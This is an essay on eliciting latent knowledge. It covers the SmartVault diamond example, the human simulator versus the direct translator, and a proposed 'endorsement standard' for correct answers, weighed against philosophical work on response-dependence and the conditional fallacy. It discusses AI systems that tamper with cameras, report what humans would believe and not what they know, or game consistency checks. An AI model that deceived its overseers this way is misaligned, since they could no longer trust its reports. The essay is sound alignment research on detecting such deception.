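# Judging an AI's answers by what humans would endorse after learning its concepts

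## Why human labels do not settle what an AI's answer should be

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts its overseers cannot check. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers commonly teach a system to answer questions by example. People write the right answers, called labels, to many questions, and training adjusts the system until its own answers match. This method relies on people knowing the right answers, but sometimes the system has information they lack. Worse, the system may represent the world in concepts that no human has, and then it is unclear what the right answer to a human question would be. One proposal, the endorsement standard, is to count an answer as correct when humans who had fully learned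 the system's concepts would endorse it. The reasons for wanting such a standard come from a thought experiment about a diamond.

### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has many sensors and actuators (doors, locks and other machinery that respond to commands). Humans can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they give the job to an AI.

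The core of that AI is a *predictor*. It takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search procedure tries many sequences. Humans judge which forecast videos look good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the vault executes the sequence whose forecast looks best. The arrangement is powerful because nobody has to understand the actions themselves.

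Some action sequences that end in a video of a diamond on its pedestal keep the diamond there, while others replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera. The human judges see the same video each time, so they cannot tell these cases apart. Christiano and colleagues say that more cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of cameras. They also dislike the idea of adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own controller.

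Yet the missing information is somewhere in the machine. A predictor that correctly forecasts the output of a hacked camera must take the hacking into account, or its forecast would come out wrong. This is roughly the sense in which the report speaks of the predictor "knowing" about the theft: some feature of its computation tracks the theft, and the tracking is part of why its forecasts are good. (The authors offer this as a set of informal criteria and do not pretend to have a definition of knowledge.)

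To let humans ask what is happening in the vault, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training the reporter requires labels. The obvious plan is to let a weak AI run the vault for a while, because its schemes are simple enough for humans to follow and its sensor tampering is crude enough for them to notice. Humans label these easy cases, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The developers hope that it will keep answering honestly once the schemes become too complicated for anyone to follow.

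### Two reporters with the same score

To show how that hope could fail, the report supposes that the predictor and the humans both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. A toy model of the vault has four nodes: whether a robber gets in, whether the camera has been tampered with, whether the diamond is in the room, and what the video shows. Arrows run from the robber to the camera and the diamond, and from both of these to the video. Together, the tables determine the probability of every combination of values, so an observer who sees one node can infer how likely each value of the others is.

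In an invented example, a robber gets in one time in ten. A robber who gets in always takes the diamond, and one time in ten also doctors the camera so that the video still shows it. With no robber, the diamond stays and the camera works. Out of 100 cases, the video shows a diamond in 91, of which 90 have no robber and one has a robber and a doctored camera. A human who sees a diamond on the screen therefore concludes that it is in the room with a probability of 90/91, or about 99%.

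The predictor's net can be much larger. It may have a node for the state of the camera's memory, and the proposed actions may corrupt that memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about (the property is the report's example). The predictor then forecasts the same reassuring video, even though other nodes in its net indicate that the diamond is almost certainly gone.

Christiano and colleagues admit that no real neural network is simply a Bayes net. They reply that a trustworthy training method should at least work in this clean case, and that a realistic, messier system probably does something similar among other things. That seems to me a fair standard for a method meant to work whatever form the predictor takes.

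Training could produce two different reporters. The *direct translator* maps what the predictor has inferred into human concepts. Suppose the predictor has a node recording what is at each point in space, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which human category its location falls under, and gives that as its answer. The *human simulator* uses only the predictor's nodes for the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast video. It runs the human's inference on them and outputs whatever a human would have concluded. In the toy vault, it would answer with 99% confidence that the diamond is there.

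The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the video shows | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors close and the robber gives up | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber visibly tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | The taping, then a photograph | No | No | No |
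| A robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, unseen | Diamond on pedestal | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
| Corrupted memory freezes the picture while a robber takes the diamond | Diamond on pedestal | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Humans can confidently label the top three rows, but the reporters give the same answers there. They therefore get the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and more rows of the same kind would not separate them. The bottom two rows would separate them, but nobody can label those rows correctly from watching the video. If such a case enters the training data with the wrong label, it favors the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. The report then considers several richer sources of training data and gives a counterexample to each.

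Penalizing complexity may not be enough to make training prefer the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues consider such a penalty because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But they object that the dictionary grows with the predictor while the human model stays the same size, so the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two once the predictor is large enough.

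Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated part of this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe an AI, its environment and its evaluator with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for decisions and rewards. They define an honest answer as the one that the AI's own model makes most probable given what the AI observes. If the evaluator is right about every case in training but wrong in some situation outside it, a training method that does not distinguish among the systems that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, then every fully capable system simulates the evaluator.

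The first of these results describes what may happen and gives no probability. It rules out a guarantee from correct feedback on behavior alone, such as labels, but it does not rule out methods that inspect a system's internals or otherwise favor some capable systems over others.

### When the concepts do not line up

In this example, the correct answer was clearly "no" because the diamond was gone, but the labels did not ensure that a reporter would give that answer. The problem gets worse when the predictor has a different *ontology*, the set of concepts and variables that a person or model uses to describe the world. *Ontology mismatch* occurs when a model's variables do not correspond to human concepts.

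The report's standard illustration is an AI whose model of a room contains only atoms and empty space, while humans think about the room in terms of rigid bodies, fluids and some complicated stuff they don't quite understand. No variable in the AI's model stands for a diamond or a pedestal. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but unlikely. They suspect that translation would be comparatively easy in this case, since people could study how the atoms make up familiar objects.

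An AI's concepts can also be more abstract than human ones. For example, an AI might make long-range social predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, with no reference to what any individual wants or believes. If we ask whether the vault's night guard trusts her employer, the AI can probably predict what the guard herself would say, and a reporter could infer from those words what a human listener would infer. But the reporter would then be simulating a human again, and it is much harder to say whether anything in the model corresponds to the trust itself.

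The authors worry most about mismatches that fit neither description, where people would not recognize the model's working parts as abstractions at all. They point to the large language models of the time, in which researchers could identify some structures but not much of the rest.

This leaves the correct answer undefined, and not just hard to find, because the direct translator relies on a function that has no general definition. The function maps the predictor's nodes to the human's. With a grid of points in space, everyone can see which function to use. For the general case, Christiano and colleagues concede in a note that they can't say precisely what these functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that each net makes good predictions because it corresponds somehow to reality, so a translator could go from the predictor's net to reality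 and from reality to the human's net. The idea is appealing, but making it a definition requires stating the correspondence between a net and reality, which nobody knows how to do for an arbitrary net.

Human labels cannot fill the gap either. Many functions from the predictor's nodes to a human concept fit every label, and the human simulator is one of them, since the forecast video is itself one of the predictor's nodes. In the vault example, people can reject the simulator because they know, independently of the labels, what a missing diamond means in terms of where things are. Without that independent understanding of the model's variables, two rival translations can agree on every labeled case and differ on the next one, and people cannot tell from the labels which is mistaken.

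Christiano and colleagues still believe that a correct reporter should exist. They suggest that once people could study a model as it ran, the true correspondence might "click into place", perhaps within a few years. But they are not satisfied with that possibility, and want a description of how people would recognize the right correspondence for any model.

### Asking only the clear questions

In the meantime the report restricts itself to *narrow elicitation*, which means asking only questions that already mean something to humans and whose answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. One example is whether a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake and run off with the original. The report sets aside border cases, such as whether it is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its atoms one by one over many years, or questions about miasma, the bad air that people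 once blamed for disease. A failure counts against a training method only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong.

The authors put off arguments about unclear cases partly because the methods they examine already fail on the clear ones. They also think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. By the time it is ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can postpone the hard questions until they are better able to answer them.

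The authors acknowledge that the restriction has a drawback. Suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain influence which number he picks when someone asks him for a random one. A reporter that attributes the choice to randomness passes the narrow test, because the human had no better explanation to begin with. A clever scheme that manipulated people this way would look like noise. The authors hope to deal with such manipulation by other means, but they say those means are unproven.

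The phrase "anyone who knew what had happened" raises a further difficulty. It appeals to a human who is better informed than the one at the screen, but under ontology mismatch the only full account of what happened may be in the model's terms. The paper relies on the same kind of human when it says that, until someone solves the problem and so makes a formal definition possible, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". That remark concerns how to tell whether a proposed counterexample is real. The arbiter is a researcher who knows the whole case, including the corrupted memory and the missing diamond, because someone invented it. With a real predictor, a human arbiter would first have to learn what happened from the model.

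Work on this problem is unfinished. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision and found that none reliably performs well on their three realistic challenges. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that must express its reasoning in natural-language statements, but acknowledge that this approach could miss beliefs that cannot be put into words. According to *Returning to ARC*, ARC is now looking for mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior to use in detecting misalignment. There is less work on the mismatch between human and AI concepts itself. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables, and leave open what an honest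 answer would be when a question concerns a variable that maps to nothing in the AI's model.

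## Stating the standard: who endorses what, and after which learning

People need the endorsement standard when a question uses a human word and nothing in the model plainly corresponds to it. The standard can be written as a schema:

> Answer *A* to question *Q* about situation *s* is correct if and only if judge *H* would endorse *A* after learning ontology *O* by path *L*.

The schema can't be used to judge an answer until someone makes the choice that each letter stands for. A new version of the vault example shows what those choices are.

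### A diamond that is new every morning

Suppose the SmartVault's AI has hit on an odd routine. Every night, while the room is dark, it takes the diamond apart and builds another from different carbon atoms, with the same cut and the same flaws, on the same spot. Nobody has touched the camera, which shows a dark room at night and a diamond by day. The predictor keeps track of atoms and the arrangements they form, and it has no variable for a single object that lasts from one day to the next. Each morning the owner, who knows nothing of the routine, puts two questions to the reporter:

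- Question 1: Does the camera show the real room?
- Question 2: Is this the diamond I put there?

The answer to Question 1 is clearly yes, though it would be no if the AI were feeding old footage to the screen. Anyone who could read the predictor well enough to follow the signal from the lens to the screen would agree. Some researchers want to stop at questions of this kind. Abram Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, quotes John Wentworth, who asked only whether there is a screen in front of the camera. Wentworth thought that letting people ask anything in natural language was harder than the rest of the problem combined, and probably not central to it. Demski himself wants the version of ELK that extracts everything humans might want to know.

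Question 2 belongs to that larger version. The atoms are different, the arrangement is the same, and no thief has been in the room. A person could know where every atom was on every night and still hesitate to say whether this is "the diamond I put there". The answer depends on what the owner's words refer to, which facts about the atoms don't determine.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case in which someone replaces a chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. They leave open whether the result is the same chair, but insist that it is unambiguously wrong to say the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. By that reasoning, the owner should at least get a truthful answer to "Has anything happened to the diamond since yesterday?" That question is narrow enough for their purposes, but the owner needs some further standard for Question 2, which is too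 broad.

### Filling the slots

| Slot | In the vault | What stays open if nobody fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer *A* | "Yes", "no", or "the same design in new atoms" | Whether the judge must pick from a fixed list |
| Question *Q* | Question 1 or 2, as the owner means it | Whether the judge answers the owner's question or a new one in the same words |
| Situation *s* | The room this morning, with its history | Whether the judge rules on the room itself or on the predictor's picture of it |
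| Judge *H* | The owner, a jeweler, a panel of either | Whose use of "diamond" counts |
| Ontology *O* | The predictor's variables for atoms and arrangements | How much of the model the judge must learn |
| Path *L* | A year of lessons, or a year of watching the model run | Who teaches, in what order, and whether another path would change the verdict |
| "Endorse" | The judge says "yes" | Whether the judge must be certain, or only find *A* more probable than its rivals |

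The standard must also specify whether the judge rules on the actual situation or on the situation as the predictor represents it. Suppose the machinery jams one night and the old diamond survives, but the predictor wrongly infers that the diamond was rebuilt as usual. A judge ruling on the actual room will say that nothing has happened to the diamond, while a judge ruling on the predictor's picture of the room will say that the atoms are new. In ordinary speech the first judge is right, but the reporter's job is to report the predictor's picture, including its mistakes. To evaluate the reporter, the judge therefore has to ask which answer would be right if that picture were accurate.

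Because the standard uses "if and only if", an answer that a fully taught judge does not endorse is not correct. If she endorses neither "yes" nor "no" to Question 2, because she now thinks the question has no answer, then a reporter that meets the standard must give some other response.

The word "would" makes the schema a claim about learning that will probably never take place. The next section discusses the problems this causes.

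### How this differs from simulating a human

The endorsement standard and the human simulator both rely on a human verdict, so they are easy to confuse. Christiano and colleagues distinguish the direct translator, which gives what the human *should* believe, from the human simulator, which gives what the human *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions. The endorsement standard also uses "would", but its supporters are betting that a judge who has learned enough would believe what she should.

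Which answers meet the standard therefore depends on what the judge has learned. If the judge is an ordinary labeler, the ontology is her everyday concepts, and the path is one viewing of the video, then the schema describes exactly the answers that the human simulator gives.

A judge can know more than that labeler without having learned everything. Christiano and colleagues still use the name "human simulator" for a reporter that reasons as well as it can within the best model of the world that humans could come to understand with the available compute. Such a reporter imitates someone who knows far more than the vault's owner, but it still misses any tampering that relies on something outside that person's model. In the rebuilt-diamond case, a judge might have learned the predictor's variables for the camera but not yet those for the pedestal at night. She answers Question 1 correctly,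 but she answers "yes, obviously" to Question 2 because she doesn't know about the rebuilding. A reporter trained to match her would give the same answer with the same confidence.

### Studying the model until it clicks

The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues contains one of the two closest statements of the standard in the literature, a passage about a correspondence that "clicks into place". They reach this idea after two other plans fail.

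In one plan, AI assistants help people do science faster, until human understanding catches up with what the predictor has learned. The objection is that training a model to predict how proteins fold, for example, might take much less computation than building one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does.

The other plan, called imitative generalization, is to search for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the videos best, and then have people adopt it. But the net that predicts best may have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". Or it may keep those labels but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices.

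People would then have a net that predicts superbly, but no idea how to use it to say where the diamond is. They would still be better off than scientists who had to discover the net from nothing, because they could watch it run. The report compares them to people living in a simulation, where the aliens running it give them the code, enough computing power to run it, and the program that turns it into a video of themselves walking around. Working out the rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could try matching its parts to familiar things, and the true match might be obvious once somebody found it.

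Christiano and colleagues do not expect anyone to have time for this study. They ask only for a description of how a team with enough time would recognize the right correspondence. In the schema, the judge is a team of humans (perhaps with AI assistance), the ontology is the net, and the path is watching the net run. Endorsement is still undefined, because nobody has said what the team would need to see before accepting one correspondence and rejecting another.

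The feeling that everything has clicked cannot fill the gap, because a wrong reading can produce it too. The report gives a reason to worry about this when it discusses interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. If a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for. A team that expects to find one lasting diamond in the predictor could assemble one from the variables for atoms, feel that everything has clicked, and answer "yes" to Question 2 on the basis of a structure the team made up.

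The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has more recently planned a different approach, which one of its researchers describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The plan is to detect structure as training adds it to a model, and to use that structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of catastrophic failure. Someone would have to specify which outcomes are catastrophic, but perhaps not translate every word an owner might use.

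### Demski's ideal human

The other close statement is more formal. Demski starts from the premise that nobody can directly compare another agent's beliefs with reality. If Alice wants to know whether Bob's beliefs are true, she has to translate them into a language they share and compare them with her own. Some terms work better for this than others. "West" means the same to both of them, while "left" depends on which way each is facing. He calls a description in shareable terms a third-person perspective.

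His Proposal 2.1 turns this into a method of translation. Someone constructs a probability distribution over every step of the predictor's computation and over human-readable events, such as "the diamond is on the pedestal". They then condition on the computation that actually took place (its *trace*) and read off the probabilities of the human-readable events, so an internal state of the predictor means whatever it is evidence for.

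Demski finds the proposal remarkably plausible if such a distribution is available, but sees two obstacles to building one. The distribution must already assign probabilities to the human-readable events in worlds that follow unfamiliar ontologies, so whoever builds it has to solve a translation problem first. It must also have the right amount of reasoning power. If it has too much, it will derive consequences that the predictor never reached, and these will be counted as the predictor's knowledge.

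Proposal 2.2 uses humanity's own distribution. For a question *X*, the reporter's answer is

> *P*<sub>H</sub>(*X* | trace)

where *P*<sub>H</sub> is the probability distribution that perfect inference on the human model of the world would give, and the trace includes the data that the predictor observed. In the same notation the human simulator gives, at best, *P*<sub>H</sub>(*X* | video, actions). The human is the same in both formulas, and only the evidence differs.

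The toy vault from the first section shows how much the evidence can matter. Only one of the 91 cases with a diamond on the screen involved a doctored camera and a theft, so a human with only the video was about 99% sure of the diamond. Now suppose that a certain pattern appears in the trace in 99% of cases with a doctored camera and in 1% of the others. Among the 91 cases, we should expect 0.99 with the pattern and no diamond, and 0.9 with the pattern and a diamond, so a human who sees the pattern should put the probability of a diamond at 0.9/1.89, or about 48%. If the pattern appears in only one in 10,000 of the other cases, that probability falls below 1%. The trace is the same in both versions, but the answer changes because of what the human knows about such patterns. The judge in the schema has to acquire this knowledge.

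Proposal 2.2 does not specify a learning path separately. An ideal reasoner who conditions on two pieces of evidence reaches the same probabilities in either order, but real learners may not. The human model must also already contain a hypothesis under which the predictor's variables make sense, because conditioning on the trace will not add one. The proposal can therefore stand in for the endorsement standard only if "the human model" includes ideas that people could come to have, not just those they have now.

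### Could anyone trust a reporter that this judge rejects?

Demski defends Proposal 2.2 by considering a rival reporter. If humans would expect the rival to do better, even after thinking about it for as long as they like, then the ideal human has already taken its advice into account. If they would not, then any success it has is just "getting lucky" from the standpoint of the human prior, and humans could never rationally trust it. Demski concludes that, in this sense, Proposal 2.2 gives the best reporter possible.

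A short mathematical argument supports the first step. If the rival works from the trace alone, its output *R* is a function of the trace, so *P*<sub>H</sub>(*X* | trace, *R*) = *P*<sub>H</sub>(*X* | trace). An ideal reasoner who already has the trace therefore learns nothing about *X* from the rival's answer. She also expects her own probability to score at least as well as the rival's under any scoring rule that rewards stating one's true probabilities.

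But "expects" here depends on her own beliefs, even if they are mistaken. Suppose she wrongly believes that the telltale pattern comes from a routine memory check and has nothing to do with the camera. Her answer then stays at 99%. In the version with rare false alarms, a rival that answers "gone" whenever the pattern appears is correct about 99% of the time, and she attributes its record to luck.

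The word "never" is also too strong. If the owner visits the vault on ten such mornings and finds an empty pedestal each time, she has an excellent reason to trust the rival. People often come to trust an instrument this way, because it keeps turning out right, well before anyone can explain why. The ideal human would agree if she conditioned on the ten visits, but the formula conditions only on the trace, and unlimited thought can't supply the missing observations. Repairing the argument would require letting the judge condition on everything humans could ever observe.

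Even with that repair, the conclusion is about which reporters people could have good reason to trust, and a reporter outside that set might still be correct.

Demski raises several of the difficulties himself. He calls the proposal "a bit absurd", since it amounts to handing people the predictor and hoping they can make sense of it. If they already had a method for that, they would use it. He grants that the proposal offers little comfort to anyone who distrusts human reasoning, and that a correct theory of how to extract latent knowledge would be much better. But he adds that such a theory would vindicate the proposal in retrospect, because people could come to trust the theory only by thinking it through. This seems right for any theory whose correctness people can recognize. Christiano and colleagues wanted someone to describe how people would recognize it, and neither text does so.

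He also sketched some approaches to a theory. Proposal 1.1 is to look for parts of the predictor whose causal structure matches that of a human model. In a weather simulation, for example, the variables affect one another much as pressure and wind do in a real hurricane. This approach fails when a system reasons backward from a new observation to its past causes, because the order of the computation no longer follows the order of events.

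Under Proposal 1.2, a reporter must also be able to alter the predictor so that it reasons as if some event had happened, and then answer further questions without being told which event it was. Humans check whether the answers are consistent with each other. Demski gives a counterexample to his own proposal: a bad reporter could store a record of the alteration somewhere inside the predictor, read it back later, and simulate a human who assumes the event happened. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on its contest for ideas about ELK, listed Demski for using the reporter to define causal interventions, not for the ideal human of Proposal 2.2.

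### The pragmatist reading

A judge who has thought and observed without limit resembles a figure from the philosophical tradition of pragmatism, which comes up in the comments on *ELK Thought Dump*. One reader recommends pragmatism, meaning that people use "know" differently in different settings. Mathematicians may say that they know a statement they cannot prove, and someone may say "I knew he was dead" about a man who has just turned up at the door. A reply calls this contextualism and keeps "pragmatism" for the view that knowledge is, roughly, whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on. (The first reader answers that the pragmatist in question was meant to be Richard Rorty and not Charles Peirce.)

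The second reading of pragmatism turns the endorsement standard into a theory of knowledge, with the scientific community as the judge and the whole future of inquiry as the path of learning. According to the same reply, this rules out on principle any ELK counterexample in which the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science. Several counterexamples in the ELK report are of this kind, including the one about the unknown property of transistors.

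How much this excludes depends on which science is meant. If it is today's science, the pragmatist has to deny that the predictor knows about the transistors, which is hard to believe when it forecasts their effects correctly. If it is the science of people who have studied the predictor for as long as they needed, the predictor can know a great deal that nobody knows yet, and the pragmatist denies only that it knows things no inquiry could ever reach. That view is easier to accept as philosophy, but it doesn't help the owner much, because a theft that nobody could ever discover would still leave her without a diamond.

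### Definition, evidence or training target

People can accept the schema and still disagree about what it is for.

Someone may take the standard as a *definition*, so that an answer is correct because suitable judges would endorse it. This makes correctness response-dependent. A fully taught judge then cannot be wrong, and every slot in the schema must be filled, because an empty slot leaves "correct" partly undefined. The definition is plausible for Question 2, since whether something is "the diamond I put there" may depend only on how well-informed speakers would apply the phrase. It is hard to accept for Question 1. If a course of lessons convinced every judge that old footage was live, the definition would make "yes" the correct answer even though the screen was showing last week's room.

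Demski describes a similar problem in mathematics. Some philosophers hold that a term's meaning lies only in how people use it in inference. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any axiom system meeting certain basic conditions has a statement, roughly "I am not provable", that the system can neither prove nor disprove but that appears to be true. If the statement is true, something other than the axioms and rules makes it true. The parallel is loose, because judges are not axiom systems. But if there are facts that judges still can't recognize after the learning, anyone who uses the schema as a definition must similarly either deny that those are facts or give up the definition.

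One can also treat endorsement as *evidence*. On this view, the state of the room doesn't depend on the judge's verdict. The verdict is evidence about the room, and other evidence can outweigh it. This view involves a claim about how reliable the verdicts are, which people can test by staging cases of tampering, teaching judges to read the predictor, and counting how often the verdicts are right.

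Demski's treatment of knowledge suggests what to count. He borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a person who knows something would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. He replaces both conditions with a high correlation between the fact and the report, and warns that a correlation that holds in training may not hold once the system is in use. Similarly, judges who do well on staged cases may not do well on real ones. For Question 2, anyone who speaks of evidence also has to say what it is evidence of, and nobody can stage a case with a known answer until that is settled.

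The third use is as a *training target*, where developers reward the reporter for giving the answers that the judge would endorse. Developers must believe that a reporter that predicts these verdicts is safe to rely on, but they need not believe that endorsement makes an answer true. They also need affordable access to actual verdicts or good forecasts of them. Christiano and colleagues have this use in mind when they suggest that people who could quickly recognize the true correspondence might use it to define a loss function. The people developers can hire will have learned only part of the model, so the reporter will learn to predict them rather than the idealized judge.

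These differences start to matter when something contradicts the judge. Suppose a carefully taught judge endorses "yes" to Question 1, and an engineer then finds a device behind the camera that plays old footage. Someone who treats her endorsement as evidence will trust her less from then on. Someone who treats it as the definition of a correct answer has to say either that "yes" was still correct or that she had not finished learning. The second reply is always available unless the slots for the ontology and the path specify in advance when learning is complete. Developers who used her verdicts as a training target have already rewarded a reporter for calling the footage live, and will keep doing so until somebody corrects the labels.

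## Choosing a conditional that does not defeat itself

The endorsement standard explains a fact about today's vault by what a judge *would* say after a course of learning that nobody has taken. Philosophers have explained color in a similar way, and color is the easy case for seeing why such explanations appeal and how they fail.

### Green leaves and pious acts

On one simple account, a thing is green if and only if it would look green to a person with normal eyesight who saw it close up in ordinary daylight. A leaf in a dark cellar is green, because it would look green if somebody carried it outside. A white cup under a green lamp is not green, even though it looks green there. So people can be wrong about colors on this account, even though it defines them by how things look to people.

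Philosophers call a property of this kind *response-dependent*, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in a 1989 paper on theories of value. The account has to describe the judge and the conditions in some detail. If the conditions are "whatever it takes to be right", every property passes the test, including the number of stars in the galaxy. Crispin Wright added in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) that the description must not rely on the facts it is meant to explain. Saying that the vault's judge has finished learning once she gives correct answers breaks this rule, because the schema is meant to explain what makes an answer correct.

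The phrase "if and only if" also leaves open which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Two people could agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, and still answer him differently. Wright calls the difference between these answers the Euthyphro contrast. In the vault example, the judges may endorse an answer because it is correct, or it may be correct because they endorse it.

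Someone who uses the endorsement standard as a definition needs the answer to be correct because the judges endorse it. Someone who uses it as evidence instead needs the state of the room to be part of what leads the judges to their verdict, as the color of a leaf is part of what leads people to call it green. Developers who use it as a training target can stay neutral between these two views on Question 2, whether this is the diamond the owner put there, but not on Question 1, whether the camera shows the real room. If the judges' verdicts on the camera come from anything other than the state of the camera, a reporter that predicts those verdicts gives no protection against a thief.

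A mixed view is also possible. Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that response-dependence leaves room for a good deal of realism. People's responses can determine which property a word stands for, while whether a particular thing has that property depends on the world. In Question 2, competent speakers would determine whether "the diamond I put there" refers to certain atoms or to a certain arrangement of atoms, and whether that thing is still on the pedestal would depend on the state of the room. This division seems right for the vault, since speakers have authority over what their words mean but not over what is in the room. But it doesn't remove the difficulty with the word "would", which affects every reading.

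### A chameleon and a lamp

Johnston imagined a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but immediately turns red when it senses that somebody is about to look at it in good light. The simple account counts the chameleon as red even in the dark, because it would look red to anyone who saw it in good light. The account fails because the conditions for judging the animal's color also change its color.

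Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, called this mistake the *conditional fallacy*. The mistake is to define a fact by what would happen in certain conditions, without noticing that those conditions would change the fact. Shope found it in the work of several leading philosophers of knowledge and in John Rawls's definition of "good".

Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, give an example from the theory of knowledge. On one theory, a person knows something only if no further truth would undermine her justification if she were justified in believing that truth. Suppose it is raining in Lima and the vault's owner has no opinion about the weather there. She knows that she doesn't believe it is raining in Lima. But if she justifiably believed it was, she could no longer justifiably think that she lacked that belief.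 The theory therefore implies, absurdly, that she doesn't now know that she lacks it.

The vault can behave like the chameleon. Suppose the AI rebuilds the diamond only in complete darkness, and the judge's learning path includes a year of watching the room at night by lamplight. The owner asks, "Did you rebuild the diamond last night?" The room was dark, so the answer is yes. If the judge had been there with her lamp, the AI would not have rebuilt the diamond, and she would have said no. If the schema uses the answer she would give had she watched that night, it counts "no" as correct, even though the question is about the diamond and not about the judge or her learning.

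The schema fails on questions about learning even when nothing in the room reacts to an observer. The sentence "No human has learned this model's concepts" is true today. But a judge who had learned them would reject the sentence if she were speaking of her own situation, because she would be a counterexample. The schema therefore counts the sentence as incorrect today.

As a more practical example, suppose the predictor represents a flaw in the vault's lock that no human has noticed. The owner asks whether any human knows a way past the lock. The correct answer is no, but the judge says yes because she has learned about the flaw. Someone who treats her verdict as evidence can notice the problem and discount her answer, but a reporter trained to predict her verdicts would learn to raise a false alarm.

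### How the definition proves too much

Alvin Plantinga turned this kind of failure into a proof in "How to Be an Anti-Realist", a lecture published in 1982. He argued against the view that truth is nothing more than what rational inquirers would believe in ideal conditions, which many readers found in Hilary Putnam's work. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, generalizes the argument to any definition of the same form.

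In the case of the vault, let *I* be the statement "Someone has completed the learning". The argument then runs as follows.

1. For every statement *p*, necessarily, *p* is true if and only if the judge would endorse *p* if *I* were true.
2. Put *I* in the place of *p*. Then *I* is true if and only if the judge would endorse *I* if *I* were true.
3. If *I* were true, the judge would endorse *I*, since she would have completed the learning and would say so.
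4. Therefore *I* is true. Someone has already completed the learning.

Nobody should be able to prove from a definition of correctness that a person has already taken a course.

The definition rules out a modest judge who finishes learning without being sure that she has finished, so the possibility of such a judge is no reason to deny step 3. In any possible situation where *I* is true, step 2 also holds, because the definition is supposed to hold necessarily. The judge would therefore endorse *I* if *I* were true, and since *I* is true there, she does endorse it. This reasoning covers every possible situation in which somebody has completed the learning, which is enough for the "would" in step 3. The argument therefore needs no separate assumption about the judge's confidence.

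Plantinga went further. Using the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, he concluded that ideal conditions hold in every possible situation. Because these conditions include an ideal thinker, and human beings might never have existed, he suggested that the only sensible way to hold this view of truth is to believe in God. Wright replies that the form of the definition is at fault. Even a realist might say that a statement is true if and only if an all-knowing being, if there were one, would believe it. The same steps would then lead to the conclusion that such a being exists, and this is not an acceptable way to prove God's existence.

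Wright adds a case that needs no chain of reasoning, the statement that ideal conditions will never hold. For the vault, this is the statement that no human will ever complete the learning, which may well be true given how long it would take. But a judge who had completed the learning would reject the statement, so the definition makes it false.

### Restricting the questions

The endorsement standard is for judging answers to questions humans ask, and few owners will ask whether anyone has finished learning the AI's concepts. Its supporters might therefore limit it to questions about diamonds, doors and cameras, and describe suitable conditions for each subject separately.

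Putnam took this approach to truth. He wrote that to judge whether there is a chair in his study, a person should be in the study with the lights on, with good eyesight and a clear head. No single situation has to be ideal for judging everything. Plantinga's substitution then seems to fail, because the best conditions for judging whether the chair is there need not be the best conditions for judging whether those conditions hold. Wright doubts that they always differ, since someone well placed to see the chair seems equally well placed to judge that she is in the study with the lights on.

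Brogaard and Salerno claim that the substitution cannot fail for the statement "Conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true". If conditions are ideal for judging this statement, then they are ideal for judging at least one statement, so the statement is true. They conclude that the definition requires every possible situation to contain someone well placed to judge something. That would make a universe without minds impossible, which is a form of idealism. Moretti, in *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, replies that a defender of the definition need not accept the controversial reading of "would" on which their proof depends.

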